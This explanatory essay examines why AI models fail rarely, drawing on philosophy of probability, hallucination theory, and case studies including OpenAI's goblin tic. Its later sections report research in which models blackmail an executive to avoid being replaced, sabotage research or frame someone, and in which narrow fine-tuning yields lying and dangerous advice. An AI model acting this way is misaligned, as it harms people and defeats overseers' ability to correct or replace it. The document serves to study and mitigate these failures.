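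Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, partly accepted this. He imagined an ideal explanation of an event, which for a deterministic process would be its complete causal history, including all the laws and mechanisms involved. Actual explanations are never this complete, but they succeed to the extent that they give true information about the ideal one. Statistics can do this even when the process involves no chance. If textile workers have high rates of brown lung disease, a correlation with cotton fibre in the air suggests that the fibre is part of the causal history. The correlation can also mislead, for example if some other factor lies between the fibre and the disease.

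Railton's main example was a gas. In classical physics, the starting positions and speeds of its molecules determine everything it will do. Physicists can still explain why it spreads evenly through its container by showing that nearly all starting arrangements lead there, so the outcome did not depend on the details. Railton compared this to learning, from an account of the First World War, that a world war would have come even without the bomb in Sarajevo.

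For a rare failure, this kind of explanation works better for the rate than for the event. The mother's wrong answer depended entirely on one detail, the number that the software drew. But if the assistant receives a million messages with the needless zero, almost any set of seeds will produce between 19,500 and 20,500 errors. The number of errors depends as little on the seeds as the spread of the gas does on the arrangement of its molecules. The other part of the base rate, that one message in 20,000 has the zero, instead summarises the conditions from which the process starts, a role that Railton also recognised in the physics of gases.

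### Roulette wheels and ignorance

A roulette wheel shows how a deterministic process can have a probability. Ignoring the green pocket, the ball lands on red about half the time, even though the speed of the spin determines its path. A slightly faster spin moves the ball from red to black, and a slightly faster one still moves it back to red. As long as the croupier's spins vary smoothly over a wide enough range of speeds, about half will land on red, whether the croupier tends to spin hard or gently. The probability of one-half therefore comes mostly from the layout of the wheel and requires only a weak assumption about the spins.

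The 2% likewise comes from the model and the message, assuming the random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Good generators satisfy this assumption, but developers can break it. If the clinics used the same seed for every conversation and the batch conditions were the same, an exact copy of the mother's message would fail either every time or never.

The 2% figure describes the model as well as the engineers' ignorance. The engineers need a probability because they don't know the seed, and someone who knew it would not say 2%. But their ignorance doesn't explain why 2% is the right figure. Suppose two engineers know equally little about the seeds, and one says 2% while the other says 20%. If they send the message 1,000 times with new seeds, they should see about twenty errors, which would show that the engineer who said 20% was wrong about the model.

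In *No interpretation of probability*, Schwarz (2017) raises a similar problem for scientific theories that use probabilities. He agrees that the probabilities in the physics of gases are not physical chances, since a cup of coffee has no tendency to be in one microscopic state rather than another right now. But he denies that they are statements about rational belief. Physicists who measure the decay of atoms have not discovered how confident people ought to be, and someone could doubt that any such rules exist without doubting the physics.

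Schwarz also rejects the view that probabilities are observed frequencies, because scientists allow the two to differ, especially when the relevant conditions are rare. If no parent has ever typed "7.0ml", for example, that message has no observed error rate, but a language model still assigns a probability to each possible reply. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that the true probabilities are those in whichever theory best combines simplicity, strength and fit with what happens. Schwarz objects that the basic laws of physics can't be about human standards for judging theories. This objection matters less for a chatbot, since nobody thinks its error rate is a basic law. Lewis's proposal suits the clinics quite well, because "2% after a needless zero, and almost never otherwise" is much simpler than a list of unlucky seeds and also covers messages that nobody has sent yet.

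Schwarz suggests that scientists use probabilities to capture noisy relationships, and that the probability statements in their theories need not be true or false. On his view, the engineer who said 20% presumably had a bad theory rather than a false one. This is hard to accept, because other engineers can calculate the number from the weights.

The ignorance view is more convincing for some of the four sources than for others. Engineers can calculate the probabilities used in sampling, and they can count how often users type a needless zero. But they usually have only one full training run of a large model, so they can't count how often such runs produce the fault. And unless the developer chose documents at random, it is hard to say what the probability of including the leaflets was. Any figure would mostly reflect someone's confidence about how the team collected its text.

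### Do training regularities support claims about other models?

Even if the 2% is a fact about the model, it may be too narrow to explain much. Philosophers often distinguish a law from an accidental pattern by whether it supports claims about cases that haven't occurred. In Hempel's example, Newton's law of gravitation implies how strongly two copper spheres of 10⁷ and 10⁸ grams would attract each other at any distance, even if no such pair exists.

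The clinics say that their assistant loses the decimal point in 2% of answers to messages with a needless zero. This statement passes this test for messages nobody has sent, but it supports no claim about a model with different training. Railton called such restricted statements "local laws" and gave the example that all Neanderthals lived in the late Pleistocene.

Even a local regularity has to describe the same kind of thing throughout. Hempel illustrated this with a made-up word, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A jump is a "fleagaroo jump" if someone examines it before the year 2000 and a flea made it, or if nobody examines it before then and a kangaroo made it. However many short flea jumps people measured in the 1960s, they would have learned nothing about the fleagaroo jumps of 2001. The name of an AI product can likewise cover different things. If a developer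 replaces the model behind "the assistant" on 1 March and keeps the name, the errors counted in February come from one set of weights and those in March from another. A failure rate should therefore refer to a particular version of a model with particular settings.

To explain the fault by the assistant's training, the clinics need a broader claim, such as that models trained on text with many missing decimal points tend to omit decimal points. This claim implies that cleaner leaflets would have led to fewer errors, and that another company's model would probably have a similar fault if it were trained on the same leaflets. The claim could be false even if this assistant was trained on the leaflets and makes the errors.

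Suppose the developer trained ten models on the same text, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. If all ten lose the decimal point in 1% to 3% of their answers to such messages, the leaflets explain most of the 2% and the randomness in training explains little. If instead nine almost never do it and the tenth does it 20% of the time, the average is still about 2%, but the leaflets only made the fault possible, not likely, and the particular training run explains why one model has it. A developer who has trained only one model can't tell from its error rate which of these situations applies.

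Some claims about training are supported by more than a single run. Kalai and colleagues derived their claim about errors from the objective of pretraining, so it applies to models that nobody has trained yet, provided that their assumptions hold. The claim about the leaflets has no such derivation, but the developer could use it to predict the effect of cleaning the text even if it held only for models of similar size and design.

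### Three ways to fail once in a million

The same base rate can also come from very different patterns of failure, and the difference affects both the explanation and the repair. Railton gave a medical example. About 99% of patients with infectious mononucleosis develop swollen lymph glands. The disease might produce swelling by a process that randomly fails in 1% of cases, or 1% of patients might have a feature that always prevents it. In the second case, he argued, the 99% would only reflect how common the feature is and would not be a law.

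The clinics' assistant lies between the two kinds of service from the first section, one where every message carries the same small risk and one where a few messages always fail:

| | Every message has the same risk | Risk follows a needless zero | A few messages always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages at risk | All | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of failure for those messages | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | Certain |
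| Base rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a failed message fails again | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | Certain |

If each use brings a new message chosen independently from the same mix, the number of failures follows exactly the same distribution in all three cases. Nobody could tell the services apart by counting failures, even over many years. The difference appears only when someone sends the same message again. Let q be the elicitation probability of a message chosen at random from the traffic, and let E stand for the average over all messages. The base rate is E[q], and the chance that a message which has failed once will fail on a second try is

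E[q²] / E[q].

For the clinics, E[q²] is 1/20,000 × (1/50)², or one in fifty million. Dividing by one in a million gives the 2% in the table.

If every message has the same risk of failure, nothing about the failed messages explains why they failed, so the explanation has to come from the model or the way the software samples from it. Blocking certain messages won't help, but the developer could have the assistant generate two answers to each message and withhold both if they disagree, since two independent draws would both go wrong only once in a trillion times.

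Where a few messages always fail, generating a second answer is useless because it will be wrong too. Lowering the temperature won't help either. But since the engineers can reproduce the failure, they can see immediately whether a repair works. To explain the failures, they have to work out what is special about these messages and how often people send them.

For the clinics, comparing two answers would reduce the errors on messages with the trailing zero from one in 50 to at most one in 2,500. Changing "5.0" to "5" before the message reaches the model would be simpler and remove nearly all of these errors.

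Hempel's search for the narrowest group would hide these differences, because once the description includes the seed and the order of computation, every case at all three services either always fails or never does. In practice, engineers should stop dividing cases into narrower groups when the remaining differences no longer help them recognise a risky case in advance. By that rule, the clinics would stop at the needless zero and leave out the seeds.

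They can't always know when they have reached that point. A developer might find that failures are spread evenly over every kind of message and conclude that every use carries the same risk. Someone might later notice that nearly all the failures happened at busy times, when the server was using large batches. The messages would have looked equally risky because the fault was in the server software, and engineers would need to repair that rather than the model.

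## How do frequencies in training text produce errors?

A language model can make errors even when its training text, unlike the clinics' leaflets, contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues proved this for base models in 2025, and for some kinds of fact their proof also gives a minimum error rate. A few trivial models make no errors, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only recites accurate documents from its training text. But both would do badly in pretraining, which rewards a model for matching the probabilities of language as a whole, including true sentences that the training text lacks.

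### From writing answers to judging them

The proof compares writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Half the examples in the judging task are valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the language the model is learning. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be picked.

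Any language model can serve as a judge. If it gives a string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the string counts as accepted, and otherwise as rejected. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong responses than right ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

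The factor of two comes from the two mistakes a judge can make. One is accepting a false string. That string appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors.

A model may also reject valid strings because it gives them low probabilities. If such strings make up 30% of real language, they add 15 percentage points to the judging error rate, since only half the examples are valid. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability on strings below the threshold. Valid strings can account for very little of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore fall on errors, which is again twice the 15%.

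The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model has no basis for favoring one date and might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and its error rate in judging is one half. The bound then gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

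### Why calibration matters

Calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often things occur. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Their proof needs only a weak version of calibration, measured by δ. This is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the share of real language those strings make up.

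Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave those strings a total probability of 50% when they make up 60% of the language, it could improve its predictions by raising all their probabilities by the same factor and lowering the rest. A model that can still be improved this simply has not finished learning. Post-training can make δ larger again. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

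### Facts that appear once

To get a number from the inequality, we need to know how many facts a model has never seen. Nobody can count these directly, but a method I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, 50 of which belong to species she has recorded only once, Turing's estimate is that the next bird has a 5% chance of belonging to a species new to her. This is because any one of the 1,000 records, had it come last, would have been a new species only if no other record was of the same species, and that is true of 50 of them.

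*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this estimate to what it calls arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One example is that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The 2025 paper extended the result to models that are asked questions and may answer "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so knowing the answers to other questions doesn't help.

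If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays do not appear at all. The model's training was independent of those dates, so the proof can treat them as if they were chosen after training. A calibrated base model still states birthdays about as often as the text does, and for these people it will be wrong 364 times in 365, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

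The number of birthdays the model saw once only helps to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the training text. It does not imply that the model gets the birthdays it saw once wrong, since the model may have memorised all of them.

With its corrections, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% and reads

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question, N is the number of examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays m is 364. With a billion examples and s at 20%, the minimum is just under 19%, less δ. With a million examples it falls below 8%.

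These corrections limit what the theorem guarantees about rare errors. Even with a billion examples, they add up to slightly more than 1%, so if only 1% of the facts appear once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most s plus a small correction, so a much higher minimum cannot hold for all calibrated models.

### From a common error to a rare one

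An error that is common for one kind of question can still be rare across a whole service. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks for a birthday and the model gets 20% of those wrong. Wrong birthdays then make up 0.002% of responses, or one in 50,000. At ten million responses a day, users would receive about 200 wrong birthdays.

Of the thousand people who ask, those asking about Einstein would almost always get the right date, and those asking about someone missing from the training text would almost always get a wrong one. If the second group asked again, they would usually get a wrong date again, though often a different one, as happened with Adam Kalai's birthday.

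The 20% also depends on who people ask about. The theorem assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the questions in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it fails. This would be true for users who ask mainly about their neighbours, but users who ask mainly about film stars would see far fewer errors than the theorem suggests.

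The theorem therefore explains an error rate and identifies the inputs responsible for it. It can also help explain a single error: if a base model states a date for a person missing from its training text, the answer has over a 99% chance of being wrong, so even Hempel could accept the missing date as the explanation of the error. But the missing date doesn't explain why the model gave 3 July rather than 15 June, since both were about equally likely.

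The theorem does not cover some well-known errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as expected, because the training text repeats them so often. But the text also repeats the titles of books and articles, which appear on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, and language models have still often invented titles. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research with invented cases. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2025 paper, suggest that poor models could be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

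The clinics' lost decimal points have a separate cause, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out." They don't analyze it formally because they consider it obvious that models can copy mistakes from their training text.

### Tests of the bound and objections to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 statements about films, giving the actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

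A figure of 50% is compatible with a bound based on 100% because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and the models became less calibrated as single appearances became more common. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model's type and size and with the data. They concluded that the theory is a good guide to the direction of the effect, but they did not use it to calculate the error rate.

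They then trained T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on made-up biographies and repeated a few of the examples many times to make calibration worse. In one run with the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. The model became overconfident about the repeated examples and produced fewer of the uncertain statements in which most errors occur.

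For GPT-2, repeating examples early in training reduced false statements by only 8% to 10%, and repeating them late increased false statements. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so the 40% may not carry over to them. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so a test by people with no connection to the theory would still be useful.

Kalai and colleagues infer from their theory that models trained not to make things up should be badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid false statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, false statements far outnumber true ones, and the training data provide no way to tell which unseen statements are true. A model that says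 anything new will therefore very probably say something false, whether or not it is calibrated. On this view, miscalibration helps only if it keeps the model closer to its training data.

Das and Srivastava also found a gap in the original theory. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training data grow and eventually guarantees nothing, which left open whether enough data would remove the errors. Kalai and Vempala closed the gap by adding an assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts, which Das and Srivastava showed was unnecessary.

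The result still relies on a strange definition of a fact, which is any statement with a positive probability in the source of the training data. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that never appears there counts as a hallucination. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for birthdays, which a model gets wrong when it hasn't seen them because there is no pattern to learn. But a model that has learned to add can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together.

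The most important limit for deployed systems is that the minimum error rate applies only to base models, as Kalai and colleagues state. They note that a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never make anything up. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, or it can reward the model for guessing, as the next section explains.

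Language models differ widely in how often they claim knowledge they cannot have. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on 200 invented names of bacteria, with an instruction to answer "NA" if a species was unknown. The worst model put 92% of the invented species in a "knowledge group" instead of the group for unknown species, and the best did so with 0.5%. None of the models can have learned anything true about these species, so missing facts alone cannot explain the gap between them. Invented names are an easier test than real but obscure ones, because "NA" is always the right answer.

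The theory also classes every answer as either valid or an error, so a birthday that is one day off counts the same as a dose ten times too large. It can help predict how often a model will be wrong about something, but not how often the error will hurt someone.

### The pull towards common wording

Frequencies can also cause errors when the prompt contains everything needed for a correct answer. Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues therefore expected them to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. The researchers also expected the likelihood of the question to matter, but less.

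One test asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. The same rule applies to every message, so a program that followed it would do equally well on all of them. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It failed on about half of the likely messages, so the likelihood of the answer explains the gap between the two groups better than it explains any one error.

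Errors can occur when the prompt favours one output and the training text favours another. For example, a patient might copy a medicine label that says to take a tablet every 36 hours into a chatbot and ask for a simpler explanation. If the label favours "36" over "24" by 100 to 1, but "every 24 hours" is 1,000 times as common in the training text as "every 36 hours", combining these odds would favour "24" by 10 to 1. Real models give the prompt far more weight than this, or they could hardly copy anything unusual. But when they do get the number wrong, we would expect them to write "24" more often than "37".

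Unlike missing facts, this mechanism explains which wrong answer a model tends to give. It also identifies inputs as risky when the right answer closely resembles a more common one. It doesn't determine how often errors occur, which depends on how strong the pull toward the common answer is in a particular model and how often users send such inputs.

The figures for GPT-4 are now dated. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated the investigation with o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. The model did better than earlier ones, but it was still more accurate and used fewer reasoning tokens on likely examples and tasks than on unlikely ones.

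That study is two years old, and the effect may be much weaker in newer models. Even a weak effect could still cause rare errors in a service with many users.

### Clues that usually lead to the right answer

A model can also learn to rely on a spurious correlation, something that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, a guide for scientists who assess the dangers of chemicals, calls this shortcut learning and warns that language models often rely on keywords and familiar phrasings instead of robust reasoning about the subject. The guide reports this from earlier research rather than measuring it.

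Sometimes a model must rely on frequencies because it can't use the words that determine the right answer. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should be completed with "her mind" and "his mind". Such a model can't tell them apart because it sees only "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

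Modern models can use the whole sentence, but training may do little to teach them to. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 training examples about a certain medicine pair children with syrup and adults with tablets. A model that chose the dose from the word "syrup" or "tablet" alone, ignoring the patient's age, would be right 99.9% of the time. Learning to use the age could correct at most one answer in 1,000, so training would only weakly favor it.

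Suppose a parent asks what dose of this medicine to give a child who has been given tablets, and the model gives the adult dose. If one message in 100 asks for a dose of this medicine, and one in 1,000 of those involves a child with tablets, such cases make up one message in 100,000. They would be equally rare in a test drawn from similar text, so the model would get an excellent score despite this error.

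Failures of this sort are among the easiest to explain individually. The model would give the wrong dose nearly every time it received the message, and engineers could test whether the word "tablets" caused the error by replacing it with "syrup", leaving the age unchanged, and checking whether the answer changed to the child's dose.

It is hard to know which experiment to run, because a message contains many words and the one that causes the error may seem irrelevant to a person. Engineers could also find a correlation in the training text that the model never uses, so they need to test the model as well as count frequencies in the text.

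### Equal scores, different failures

In the medicine example, the model could learn either clue. A model that used the word would score 99.9% on an ordinary test, and one that used the age would score 100%, a difference that other errors could easily hide. Researchers call the result underspecified when a training procedure and its tests leave such choices open.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, showed that this happens in practice. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and checked that performance on ordinary test data stayed the same. Then they gave the models stress tests, which focus on particular conditions that might matter in use. In image recognition, medical scan analysis, language processing and prediction from patients'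 records, models that did equally well on the ordinary tests differed on the stress tests.

This result is distinctive because some models got worse by more than others. If conditions had simply become harder, all the models should have got worse by about the same amount. A developer could not have predicted from the ordinary scores which models would be least affected.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss in overall test scores. A test of 10,000 questions might include only one about a child with tablets. If one model always fails such questions, another never does, and the models otherwise score the same, their scores differ by only 0.01 percentage points. A developer who chose between them by score would in effect be choosing at random, but the choice would determine whether the service has the fault.

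Underspecification therefore explains why one model has a fault that another model trained the same way lacks. It can't explain a single output without knowledge of what the faulty model learned, and it can give a failure rate only as an average over many training runs. The 2020 experiments used systems built for particular tasks, which are much cheaper to train repeatedly than today's largest language models. It is reasonable to expect similar variation in these larger models, but the 2020 results cannot show how much.

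### Telling the causes apart

These causes can look alike, since each may produce a confident wrong answer to an unusual kind of question. Sending the same message many times is a good first test to tell them apart. If the model has no information about the fact, its wrong answers should vary between attempts, as with the birthdays. If common wording is pulling it away from the right answer, it should keep making the same familiar mistake.

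A misleading clue in the message, like common wording in the training text, tends to produce the same mistake each time, so engineers have to change the message to find out which is the cause. For the tablets that must be taken every 36 hours, they could change the label to say 24 and see whether the errors disappear. They could also keep the 36 and change the medicine's name or the wording around it. If the second change removes the errors, the model was relying on something in the message that should not have mattered.

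The causes can also combine. A model might follow the misleading clue only because its training text contains too few exceptions, and might have learned to use the patient's age if training had started from another random seed. Adding more examples of children with tablets would then be a sensible repair. But if the engineers retrain the model with these examples, they should also retrain it without them, to check whether the fault would have disappeared anyway.

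## How do rewards and gaps in later training produce misbehaviour?

The minimum error rate for facts that appear once applies only to base models, and post-training can bring a model's error rate below that minimum or raise it further above. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says it doesn't know has none. A developer who uses the same scoring in training, or who releases whichever version does best on such tests, will therefore favour models that guess.

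Side effects like this are hard to trace in commercial models because developers publish little about their rewards and training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. It gives an unusually complete explanation of why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. The behaviour was harmless, but the mentions are easy to count.

### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked the team to include them in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, including "because ovens are filthy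 little goblins".

The team wasn't alarmed by the numbers until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality was therefore statistically relevant in Salmon's sense. But its prompt called only for playful language and did not mention creatures, so OpenAI thought the personality explained the habit only in part.

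During reinforcement learning, one reward signal encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this signal tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

A reward can make a model use a word more often without anyone intending it. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a task, and training raises the probability of every token in the answers that score above the group's average. If playful answers score well and some of them contain "goblin", the word becomes more likely too, even if it contributed nothing to the score. The 76.2% figure shows that creature words accompanied higher scores. The engineers could test whether the words caused those scores by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answers again.

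The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers written without it. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 3 in 100, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 other answers to 3 in 10,000.

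The company measured this parallel rise and inferred that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. The inference is reasonable, but some other part of training that favoured creature words everywhere could also have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but the company did not report one.

OpenAI also proposed a feedback loop. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen examples. If those answers contain goblins, the next model learns to mention goblins more often, and its answers may be reused in turn. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The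 data therefore contained the examples a loop would need, but the search didn't show how much of the increase the loop had caused. GPT-5.5 fits the theory, because it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures in one version of GPT-5.4 dropped after the personality was retired. The drop doesn't test the explanation, because the personality had produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions and retiring it would have reduced them whatever the cause. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause, so engineers added an instruction to the system prompt of Codex, a coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

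None of this explains why the models mentioned goblins in the first place. In the standard mathematical treatment of this kind of training, the model seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The best probability for an answer y is then

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward multiplies a probability that the model already has. If that probability is zero, it stays at zero. The Nerdy reward can therefore explain why goblins became more common, but something earlier must explain why there were any goblins to reward, and why they were not hedgehogs. OpenAI says only that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

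### Retraining without the suspected cause

Researchers can run the missing experiment on models with public training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Chunky Post-Training* with Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2. Its fine-tuning data include about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something he did not, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers deny that he invented it. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

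The false denials became less common when the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples or added correctly answered questions about true inventions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a word and a reward, because the researchers tested the suspected cause by changing it.

The 250 examples make up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's 940,000 fine-tuning examples. Each correctly rejects the claim it addresses, so an engineer checking them one by one for mistakes would have found none. But the data contained too few questions in the same form about true inventions, so the model could do well in training by denying every claim of that form.

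### Blackmail and a gap in safety training

A gap in the training data may also explain a much more serious behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested 16 leading models as email assistants at fictional companies. In one test, the model was instructed to serve American interests. It read emails showing that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Qwen3-235B in 9%.

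The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way for the model to protect its goal. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models misbehaved. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real use.

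The blackmail was therefore a frequent response to a rare situation. If one use in ten million reproduced these conditions, Claude Opus 4 would resort to blackmail in slightly less than one in ten million uses (its base rate), but in 96% of the uses where the conditions arose (its elicitation probability). Hempel could explain any single case by citing the situation and the model's tendency, but that would not explain how training produced the tendency.

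Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a report by researchers at Anthropic, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had rewarded such behaviour by mistake.
- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training for technical skills.
- Safety training had not covered situations like this, so the model fell back on patterns from pretraining.

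The researchers concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools such as email. This had been enough for chatbots, but Claude 4 also had to act on its own. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction in which an AI turns against people.

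In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. We would expect this if safety training had shaped how the model writes as Claude more than how it writes as other AIs. However, the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

The researchers also tried to change the pretraining pattern directly by training a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it the same chat training as a comparison model. It misbehaved significantly less than the comparison model, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

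Finally, Kutasov and colleagues trained several models with reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at harmlessness, and the models' behaviour improved. If training of this kind had been rewarding blackmail by mistake, their behaviour should have got worse. The researchers take the result as evidence against both of the other explanations, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that the behaviour spread from training for technical skills, because these runs left that training out. The success of the stories doesn't identify the cause either, since stories about well-behaved AIs might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it.

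The researchers then compared ways of filling the gap. These figures are for Claude Sonnet 4 and average three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Added training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| About as much, with answers that reason about ethics | About 3% |
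| 85 million tokens of such answers | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour did little by themselves, even though their scenarios closely resembled the tests. The advice conversations, in which the model never faced a dilemma itself, worked as well as 28 times as much training on similar scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the company's "constitution", its description of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment that measured only blackmail, documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs lowered the rate from 65% to 19%.

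If a gap in training caused the blackmail, a developer can train the model to behave well in situations like the test without fixing its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee that it is safe in every situation.

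### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow task can also make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

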